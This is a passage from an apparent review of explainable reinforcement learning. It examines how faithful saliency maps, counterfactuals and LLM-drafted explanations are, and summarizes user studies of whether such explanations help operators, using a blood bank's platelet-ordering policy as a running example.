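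In Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out a wall of bricks. A popular claim is that agents learn to aim at a tunnel through the wall, and saliency maps mark the tunnel strongly. Atrey and colleagues reasoned that if the agent recognizes tunnels, the marking should follow a tunnel that moves. They tested this by shifting the bricks sideways in an editable version of the game. The marking got weaker as the tunnel moved left, and it didn't recover when they moved the ball and paddle left too.

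This undermines the inference from the map, but it doesn't settle whether the agent aims at tunnels. Atrey and colleagues measured the map after the change, not where the ball went. An agent could aim at tunnels on both sides even if its scores react more strongly on one side. Counting how often the ball enters the tunnel before and after the shift would test this more directly.

Their second game, Amidar, resembles Pac-Man. The maps marked the displayed score about as strongly as the player's own figure. The team altered only the display, for example by freezing the score, replacing it with random numbers or making it count down. Over 50 runs with each alteration, the agent earned less, often because it died early, and the size of the loss depended on the alteration. The maps hardly changed. The correlation between the change in reward and the change in marking was between 0.04 and 0.27.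 So the maps correctly marked the score as something the agent used, but nobody could have used them to predict which alterations would reduce its reward the most.

The team also had the impression that the maps marked enemies more strongly when they were close to the player. In 1,000 frames of play, the team found no consistent relation between an enemy's distance and how strongly it was marked, and moving enemies nearer or farther had almost no effect on the marking.

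The study covers two games and one training algorithm, so it can't show how often saliency maps mislead in general. But its distinction between changing the image and changing the game is useful well beyond Atari. Most saliency methods blur or mask pixels, which gives the network an image that the game could never produce. Atrey and colleagues instead changed the game and used the image it rendered. For a blood bank, setting an input to zero is like masking pixels, and changing the stock in the simulator is like changing the game. To test whether the network responds to age and not just to the total, an analyst could swap two fresh units for two older ones, using only age classes that can occur on that weekday, and see whether the order changes.

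### Scrambling the network

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo et al., 2018) proposed a check that requires no hypothesis about the agent. The analyst computes an explanation, replaces the network's trained weights with random ones and computes the explanation again. Everything the network learned is in its weights, so an explanation that stays the same can't be describing what it learned.

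Their illustration is a function with two inputs:

f(x) = w1 x1 + w2 x2

The gradient of this function is (w1, w2). With weights of 3 and 1, the first input matters most. If scrambling changes the weights to 0.2 and −2, the second input matters most, so the gradient passes the check. On a real network, the analyst can scramble all the layers at once, one layer at a time, or cumulatively from the output back toward the input. In a related test, the analyst trains a second network on data with shuffled labels and checks that its explanations differ from the original's.

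The review *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) reports that two popular methods, Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM, produce maps that do not depend on the network's parameters or training data, even though both methods had scored well on other measures. Such maps can still look good, just as an edge-detecting filter will neatly outline a dog in a photograph without containing any information about the network.

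Later work made the verdicts less certain. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) reports that results depend on how the analyst randomizes the weights. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that they also depend on the task. If every image has one object on a blank background, a trained network and a random one may both react mainly to the object, and the similarity between their maps would then reflect the images more than the method. Guided Backpropagation passed when it was tested on images built with several objects, only one of which determined the label.

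A pass is also weaker evidence than a failure. A method that turned the weights into meaningless noise would pass too, because different weights would produce different noise. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applies the check to a new type of image classifier and finds little similarity after scrambling. This result doesn't justify the paper's conclusion that the marked regions are what the model really sees.

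For the platelet policy, the check would take an analyst very little time. Permutation tends to rank an input highly if its values vary a lot, and it could do so for a random network too. The analyst could scramble the network 100 times, rank the inputs each time and count how often the age of the stock comes first. If it usually does, the same ranking for the trained network is little evidence of what the network learned in training.

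### What the agent was trying to achieve

Operators often explain each other's actions by their purpose, and may want a policy's actions explained the same way. In *What Did You Think Would Happen?*, Yau, Russell and Hadfield (2020) define an agent's intended outcome as the future states that its value estimates are based on. They argue that these states cannot in general be recovered from the trained values.

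Their proof uses an example in which an agent chooses twice between going up and going down. Choosing the same direction both times earns 2, and switching earns 1. The value of the start is therefore 2 whether the agent goes up twice or down twice. When several policies are optimal, the same value can correspond to different future paths.

The theorem rules out only predicting an agent's future from a value alone, for instance by training a program to guess an agent's plans from those of earlier agents with similar values. An analyst who has the values of every state and knows where each action leads can still find a definite route by starting with "up" and then taking the best action in each state. For Gross's policy, the analyst doesn't need values, because the induced chain gives the probability of every future state.

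But the chain gives the futures that will happen in the model, and these can differ from the ones that shaped the agent's choices during training. Yau and colleagues therefore record the latter as training proceeds. Alongside each value Q(s, a), the program keeps a belief map H(s, a), which lists how often the agent should expect to visit each state and take each action later on, with distant visits counting less. Whenever training updates Q, the program also updates H:

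H(s, a) ← H(s, a) + α [1(s, a) + γ H(s′, a⁺) − H(s, a)]

Here α is the learning rate, 1(s, a) counts the present visit, and a⁺ is the action with the highest value in the next state s′. Multiplying each expected visit by its reward and adding up the results gives Q(s, a) exactly if Q and the expected visits both start at zero and the program stores them in tables. The guarantee doesn't hold for neural networks, because they start from random weights, but the method still gave useful results in tests with them.

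Yau and colleagues trained one blackjack agent well and another on a small, fixed set of past games. The second agent stopped drawing cards too early because it overestimated how often drawing would take it over 21, as its belief map showed. Simulating the agent's actual games would not reveal this overestimate, since the simulator deals from a fair deck.

A blood bank would have to decide on this before training. It would also need to group similar states, because otherwise each belief map for Gross's model would have at least 1.7 million entries.

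*The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) defines intention through an intervention. An agent intended an outcome if another action would be just as good once it was guaranteed to lead to the same outcome. If a robot surgeon operates and the patient dies, the surgeon did not intend the death, because a guarantee that the patient would also die without surgery would not make withholding surgery as attractive as operating.

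We can apply the definition to the earlier Friday example, where an order of 14 had a total value of −22.6 and an order of six had −26.0. If an order of six were guaranteed to lead to no more shortage than an order of 14, its shortage value would rise from −17.0 to −12.0 and its total to −21.0, which is better than the total for 14. Avoiding shortage was therefore an intended outcome. Giving six the same waste as 14 lowers its total to −27.0, so 14 is still the better order and the waste was a side effect. This test is only as reliable as the values for each objective.

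### Predicting first, then intervening

Kim and colleagues turn such interventions into a routine. Their system takes an explanation drafted by a language model and handles it as a set of guesses:

1. Split the draft into separate claims about the policy.
2. For each doubtful claim, choose a change to the state and write down what the policy should do if the claim is true.
3. Make the change, run the policy and record its action.
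4. Keep the claims that passed, remove or rewrite those that failed, and leave out the undecided ones or mark them as uncertain.

If a draft explanation is that the agent made a pickaxe to get iron, the system can test it by removing the iron from the scene. If the agent still makes the pickaxe, the explanation fails the test.

The test used three policies for the survival game. One was rewarded for progress toward diamonds, another was rewarded for hoarding items, and the third was penalized for attacking monsters. The benchmark has 41 questions about these policies. A language model reads each answer, proposes five edited states, and uses the answer to predict the policy's action in each. The policy is then run in those states, and the answer's score is the share of correct predictions.

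| How the explanation was written | Fluency | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Language model alone | 0.99 | 0.14 |
| With explanation tools | 0.99 | 0.17 |
| With tools and a second look at the draft | 0.96 | 0.18 |
| With tools and tested claims | 0.97 | 0.46 |

Asking the model to reconsider its own draft made almost no difference, so the improvement came from running the policy. When the team compared the last two methods on identical drafts, testing claims scored higher in 34 of the 41 scenarios.

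We should be careful with the 0.46 because the system filters claims by editing states and the benchmark scores them the same way, which probably gives the system some advantage. The edits also depend on the answer, so an answer that makes a few simple claims may get easier edits. Kim and colleagues acknowledge this and add that the score is not the share of true statements. They used language models from a single family throughout and no human readers. Still, explanations with near-perfect fluency supported correct predictions less than a fifth of the time.

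### Known flaws, baselines and repeats

In most of these tests, nobody knows the right explanation in advance. An analyst can get around this by planting a flaw. For the blood bank, the analyst could add a meaningless input, such as the number of the delivery van, and set up the simulator so that the number always matches the weekday. The network may come to rely on the van number, or it may use the weekday instead, so the analyst changes only the van number to find out. The analyst then runs each explanation method on the flawed network and on a clean one, and counts how often it finds the van number and how often it raises a false alarm. The test with images of several objects follows the same idea, since the researchers knew which object decided the label.

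A method should also beat an explanation written without access to the policy. Kim and colleagues ran their comparison on three familiar data sets about diabetes, credit and re-arrest, where guessing would score 0.5. A language model that had never queried the classifiers scored 0.74, slightly above the 0.70 of the system that tested its claims. Its answers were apparently based on general knowledge of what predicts diabetes, on the assumption that the classifier had learned the same. When the team removed the most important input and retrained the classifiers, the language model's score fell, while the other system's stayed about the same at 0.71. In a blood bank, anyone could guess that a policy orders more before weekends, so a correct explanation of that pattern is poor evidence that a method has found out anything about the network.

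Another baseline is a set of random explanations. *Explaining Learned Reward Functions with Counterfactual Trajectories* (Wehner, Oliehoek and Siebert, 2024) explains a learned reward function by showing two courses of action from the same starting point, with the reward for each. The team trained a small neural network on such pairs, either carefully chosen or random, and tested whether it could predict the reward for new courses of action. The explanations helped, although the predictions stayed imperfect. All the pairs are true because the rewards come from the function itself, so this test measures how much can be learned from an explanation. The team points out that a network doesn't learn the way people do.

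Finally, an analyst should repeat the test on policies trained with different random seeds. Hussing and colleagues found that such policies can behave very differently even when their returns are similar, so an explanation that is faithful to one policy may be false of its replacement. If the explanation method involves random choices, such as which states it samples, the analyst should also repeat the test on the same policy.

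### When the measures disagree

Even with the same network and the same state, two measures of faithfulness can prefer opposite explanations. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, prove this for three common ones. Sufficiency keeps only the inputs that an explanation names and measures how far the model's support for its decision drops, so a small drop is good. Comprehensiveness removes the named inputs and keeps the rest, so a large drop is good. Infidelity applies to explanations that give each input a number. It is the average of

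(predicted change − actual change)²

over many changes to the inputs, where the prediction comes from those numbers.

The first two can conflict, as an invented case shows. On a Friday with low stock, the network gives an order of 14 a probability of 0.9. The network can detect Fridays from either the weekday input or the pattern of empty age classes. Given only that it is Friday, the probability is 0.7, and given only that stock is low, it is 0.4. One explanation names the weekday and another names low stock.

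| Input named | Probability with only this input | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Probability without this input | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekday | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.0 |
| Low stock | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.2 |

The weekday scores better on sufficiency, and low stock scores better on comprehensiveness. Both results are correct, because the weekday alone goes a long way toward producing the order, but the network can also produce the order without it.

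Shanklin and colleagues conclude that the word "faithful" leaves open which changes to compare, what result counts in the explanation's favor and how to combine the results. The purpose of the explanation has to justify these choices. They apply this to the notices that American lenders must send to applicants they reject, and find that the legal setting supports some of the choices in one bank's procedure but leaves others unresolved. A blood bank manager worried about a missing record should ask for comprehensiveness, because it shows what happens without the input. A manager who wants to know which circumstances are enough to trigger a large order should ask for sufficiency.

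### How each kind of explanation can be false

The rival proposals for what to give an operator run different risks:

| What the operator gets | How it can be false | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Values for each objective | Errors in two objectives cancel out in the total | Simulate both orders and average each penalty |
| Probability of an outcome | The model differs from the real bank, or the label differs from what people take it to mean | Compare the model with records, and read the label's definition |
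| Ranking of inputs | It reflects impossible states, or survives scrambling | Change the stock in the simulator, and scramble the weights |
| A state that would change the order | It can't occur, so the answer is correct but irrelevant | Look for the state in the induced chain |
| Rules fitted to the network | They differ in rare but dangerous states, or match for other reasons | Compare outcome probabilities, and change inputs that the rules ignore |

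A probability calculated from the induced chain does not have to be tested by experimenting on the network, because the calculation already uses the network's actual order in every state. If the model is right, the probability is true of the policy.

An explanation of a policy's reasons can be false even when the model is perfect. Testing it requires changing an input and observing the result. The choice of result matters, because an input can strongly affect the network's scores but make little difference to the outcome, as with the exact rating of bridge 1.

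## Whether explanations help operators

An explanation can be accurate but useless to the manager, like a complete printout of the policy's orders. Researchers have to test an explanation on people to find out whether it helps, and they often don't. Towers, Du and colleagues note in *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification* (2025) that only 16 of the 74 papers in an earlier survey of explainable reinforcement learning included user studies.

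### What a study can measure

Gyevnar and Towers (2025), in *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, recommend measuring whether an explanation changes what people do, using tasks that have a right answer. They object that the easiest approach, asking people whether they understood an explanation, liked it or trust the policy more because of it, only reveals opinions. The first four rows of this table adapt tasks from the paper's list to the blood bank. The last two are not on the list but are closer to what an operator has to decide.

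| Task | Question for the manager | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Predict the next action | How many units will the policy order today? | People may guess correctly without the explanation |
| Identify the goal | Does this policy care more about shortage or waste? | The researchers need several policies with different rewards |
| Find a change of state | What stock would lead to an order of six instead of 14? | Some explanations contain the answer |
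| Complete a task with the policy | How much shortage and waste do the two of you produce? | The result may be good without any explanation |
| Spot a flawed policy | Which of these two policies mishandles Fridays? | Someone has to plant the flaw |
| Override at the right time | Do you accept this order? | Bad orders may be rare |

Gyevnar and Towers also recommend a comparison group that gets no explanation. Without one, researchers can't distinguish a helpful explanation from an easy question.

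People's ratings of an explanation can still indicate whether they are likely to adopt a tool, and comparing their confidence with their accuracy shows whether the explanation has misled them. Some recent studies therefore collect ratings and also test understanding. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (2025) describes a randomized trial with 70 people recruited online. It tests whether an explanation helps them recognize the cause of an agent's failure, and separately whether it affects satisfaction, trust and mental effort.

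The wording of a task also affects what it measures. *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (2025) asks observers of a simulated rescue team whether an explanation is reasonable, whether it is helpful, and what the agent will do next according to the explanation. The last question tests whether people can follow the explanation. If the explanation is false, someone who follows it perfectly may predict the wrong move.

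### Reward bars, saliency maps and policy summaries

In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019) tested 124 people at Oregon State University, none of whom had studied computer science or taken an AI course. The participants watched an agent play a simple strategy game. At 14 points they predicted which of four targets it would attack, and then saw its choice. One group also saw bars showing the reward the agent expected for each objective. A second group saw saliency maps, a third saw both, and a control group saw neither. At the end, everyone described how the agent made its decisions, and the researchers scored the descriptions.

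Only the group that saw both explanations scored significantly higher than the control group. When the researchers pooled the groups, the reward bars had a clear effect (p = 0.012), while the effect of the saliency maps could more easily be due to chance (p = 0.086).

The agent also wrongly predicted heavy penalties for hitting friendly units when it was attacking enemies, because it had sometimes attacked friendly units at random during training. Eight participants noticed this flaw, all of whom had seen the reward bars. This is some evidence that showing objectives separately helps people find faults, though most of those who saw the bars missed this one.

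The results for predictions were mixed. At three of the 14 points, the group with both explanations predicted worst and the control group predicted best. The group with both also exceeded the time limit 17 times, while the other three groups did so ten times in total. No group got better at predicting over the session. *Transparency and Explanation in Deep Reinforcement Learning Neural Networks* (2018) had found in an earlier experiment that saliency maps were no more helpful than plain screenshots for predicting what a Pac-Man agent would do.

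Reward bars explain one decision at a time, while a policy summary shows a short selection of moments from the policy's behavior, usually those where the choice of action matters most. For the blood bank, it might show several Fridays with low stock and leave out ordinary Tuesdays. *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Septon, Huber and colleagues, 2022) tested the two methods separately and together. After screening, the study had 127 crowd workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk for a driving game and 159 for Pac-Man. For each pair of rewards, participants said which one the agent valued more, or that it valued both equally.

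The bars improved the answers in both games. The summaries helped only in Pac-Man, and adding them to the bars gave no significant further gain overall. The combination did seem to help when an agent's rewards were close in size, as with a driving agent that earned eight points for speeding up and five for changing lanes. For that agent, 55% of the answers were right with bars and a summary, 44% with bars and randomly chosen moments, 26% with a summary alone, and 18% with random moments alone. Guessing would get 33% right.

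Septon and colleagues acknowledge that the task may have favored the bars, which come close to stating the answer. Their agents also used the hybrid reward architecture, which trains each component as if all later actions would serve that component alone. The bars therefore correctly showed which estimates drove the agent's choices, but not necessarily which rewards it would go on to collect. A participant could rank the agent's priorities correctly and still be wrong about what would happen next.

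*Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Counterfactual Action Outcomes* (Amitai, Septon and Amir, 2023) introduces COViz, a method that shows what would happen if the agent took its second-best action. It lets the policy continue for seven steps after that action and displays the resulting path next to the one the agent chose. In two studies with the driving game, participants ranked the agents' preferences more accurately when they saw both these paths and reward bars than when they saw only one of them.

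A blood bank could display its projected stock over the next few days after an order of 14 and after an order of six. The display would have to show several possible levels of demand, because showing only a quiet weekend would make the smaller order look safe.

### Predicting a policy and choosing one

A manager who can predict what each policy will do may still make a bad choice about which one to deploy. Gajcin and Dusparic compared their RACCER counterfactuals, which are states the agent could actually reach, with counterfactuals from a neural network that alters the state directly. The 121 participants, recruited from an online platform and screened with attention checks, studied two agents in a small grid game. One agent walked around walls to save costs, and the other chopped through them to save time.

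Those who had seen RACCER's examples predicted 76% of the agents' later actions correctly, compared with 71% for the other group. The difference was small but significant. But when asked which agent they would use to keep costs low, and which to finish quickly, they chose correctly 53% of the time, compared with 59% for the other group. That difference could easily be due to chance, and guessing would be correct 50% of the time. The study had no group without explanations, so it doesn't show that either kind of explanation was better than none.

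*GANterfactual-RL* (2023), which introduced the neural network method, similarly reports that counterfactuals helped people understand the agents' strategies but not choose the right agent for a task. This may be because each counterfactual describes a single situation, so people have to combine many of them to understand the whole policy. Comparisons of whole plans may work better, as they did in Sukkerd and colleagues' test.

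### Confident and wrong

In one of the most direct recent comparisons of explanation types, Towers and colleagues trained four agents to play Ms. Pac-Man with different goals: eating dots, eating energy pills and ghosts, surviving, and losing a life as fast as possible. A hundred people from North America and the United Kingdom saw explanations of single moments in the game and picked the agent's goal from the four. Each person answered four questions for each type of explanation.

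| Explanation | Correct answers | Self-rated understanding (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Video of a similar moment from training | 53.0% | 3.56 |
| Forecast of rewards over the next 40 steps | 34.9% | 3.01 |
| Sentence describing the next action | 28.7% | 3.50 |
| Saliency map | 22.5% | 3.23 |

Guessing would be right 25% of the time. People rated the sentence about the next action almost as highly as the video, yet it barely helped them. The forecast, which comes from Towers's earlier work, worked well only for the agent that was trying to lose a life. That agent was the only one with negative rewards, so people only had to look for a minus sign.

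Participants also rated their confidence in each answer. They were confident or very confident in 859 of the 1,600 answers, but only about 38% of those were correct. For the sentence about the next action, the "very confident" answers were right 21% of the time, which is worse than guessing. Confidence was a reasonable guide to accuracy only for the video.

Some participants found the instructions confusing, and four questions per explanation is a small test. Towers helped develop both of the methods that did best, so an independent repeat would be useful. Two other studies also found a gap between ratings and results. In Septon and colleagues' Pac-Man experiment, people rated summary videos about as highly as reward bars, although the bars led to better answers. In *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025), 20 participants with an average age of about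 23 each tried two kinds of summary. They answered more questions correctly with the new kind but showed only a limited preference for it.

A blood bank that picked an explanation tool by asking its staff which one they liked could therefore easily pick the wrong one.

### From players to operators

These participants were mostly students and crowd workers watching games, so the results are weak evidence about experienced operators on shift. Explanations might help those operators either less or more. A manager who has ordered platelets for ten years may already predict a sensible policy well, which leaves less for an explanation to add. But the manager may also get more out of a good explanation, because they know what an unusually large order on a Thursday could mean. They would also use the tool for months, while Anderson and colleagues' participants saw 14 decisions in one session.

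Some studies now have people work alongside the agent. *Evaluating XAI Support From A Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning Policy in Human-Agent Collaboration* (2026) has players share a kitchen with an agent in the game Overcooked, with text explanations, spoken explanations or none. This is closer to an operator's job than watching the agent, since a player has to decide and act while reading or listening. But the players are young adults (average age 25), and each game lasts 80 seconds.

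*A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (2025) describes GridOptions, one of the first AI-based decision support tools deployed in a power grid control room. It gives operators several plans for relieving congestion and leaves the decision to them. The paper recommends introducing such tools gradually so that operators can learn to use and trust them. The deployment didn't test explanations, so it can't show whether operators choose better plans when they know the reasons for them. The format may still be worth copying. A manager who sees three possible orders, with the expected shortage and waste for each, can compare them without first rejecting a recommendation.

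Operators may also have little time. In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Decisions in Self-adaptive Systems*, Gajcin, Rosero and Dusparic (2026) generated counterfactuals for a policy that moves bicycles between stations in a simulated bike-sharing system. The methods that search for reachable states took between 35 seconds and more than three minutes per explanation. A neural network took less than a millisecond after many hours of training, but 18% of its counterfactuals were impossible, such as a station holding more bikes than it has room for. Three minutes is acceptable for a manager who places one order a day, but could be far too long for a grid operator dealing with a fault.

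Even a correct and quick explanation may not persuade operators to use a policy. Lademann and colleagues warn that a well-performing policy can run a plant in a way that looks very different from the familiar rule-based controller, which may make operators less willing to accept it. On this view, explaining individual actions isn't enough, because the overall pattern bothers the operator. A blood bank manager used to steady daily orders might object to a policy that orders nothing on Tuesdays and twice as much on Wednesdays, even if every order came with a good reason.

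The concern is plausible, but Lademann and colleagues present it as a judgment, not as the result of a survey or experiment. Acceptance is also a poor goal by itself. Their learned policy did better than the old controller in simulation but worse on four of five measures on the real plant, so an explanation that persuaded doubtful operators to accept it would have done harm.

### Reliance on a wrong policy

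True information can also give people too much faith in a policy. In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Policies through Counterfactual Trajectories*, Frost, Watkins and colleagues (2021) trained an agent to reach a goal in a small world of four rooms. It usually succeeded when it started in the room where it had trained and usually failed when it started in another one. Crowd workers watched ten clips of the agent, then tried to pick which of three videos showed how it behaved when it started in the other room.

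Only 4% of answers were right after people watched clips chosen at random from the training room, and 15% were right after they watched clips of the moments when the agent was most certain of its action. Both results are worse than the 33% expected from guessing. The researchers' own method, which moves the agent to a wide range of places and shows what it does there, raised the figure to 36%, significantly better than the other two but hardly above guessing. In a second task, people predicted whether the agent would succeed from a given place, and the type of clip made no significant difference.

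Only ten people saw each type of clip in the first task, so the exact figures aren't reliable. But Frost and colleagues noticed that many participants assumed an agent that does well in one situation does well everywhere, which makes the mistake easy to understand.

*XRL-Bench* (2024), which introduces a set of computed tests for explanations, raises the related worry that relying too much on human evaluation may reward explanations for being persuasive, because people tend to favor simple ones. The paper therefore focuses on fidelity and on stability, meaning whether similar situations get similar explanations. This is a good argument against ratings, but a weaker one against giving people tasks with a right answer, since a persuasive but false explanation should lead them to wrong answers. Measuring fidelity also doesn't show whether a manager will notice a bad order.

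Gyevnar and Towers suggest a better standard when they write that a good explanation teaches people when to trust an agent and when to contest its decisions. The natural test is how many of the policy's errors an operator catches. But a manager who rejected every order would catch every error, so a study also has to count the good orders that the manager overrides.

In an invented example, the policy recommends a bad order on five days out of 100. The operator loses ten points for accepting a bad order and one point for overriding a good one. One explanation is persuasive whether or not the order is good, and another points out whatever is unusual about the day.

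| | No explanation | Persuasive explanation | Explanation of what is unusual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad orders caught (of 5) | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| Good orders overridden (of 95) | 10 | 2 | 8 |
| Correct decisions (of 100) | 87 | 94 | 91 |
| Total cost | 40 | 42 | 18 |

The persuasive explanation leads to the most correct decisions. Most orders are good, so almost anything that makes the manager agree more often will raise the share of correct decisions. The manager accepts 97 of the 100 orders, which would look like a success in a study of trust. But this explanation is the most expensive of the three, because the manager catches only one bad order.

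None of the user studies described here measured overrides in this way. A blood bank could do it, but with one order each weekday and an error rate of 5%, a manager would face only about 13 bad orders a year. Rather than wait for those, researchers could test managers on a simulator with planted errors, such as a missing delivery record or a policy that orders too little on Fridays. One group would see the explanation, and another would see only the recommended order and the stock.

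By the usual statistical standards, the researchers would need a little over 20 bad orders in each group to distinguish a catch rate of 40% from one of 80%, and nearly 400 in each to distinguish 40% from 50%. Both figures assume independent decisions, so ten decisions by one manager provide less evidence than one decision each by ten managers. The researchers would also have to keep the planted errors fairly rare, because managers who see a bad order every few minutes will be more suspicious than they would be at work.
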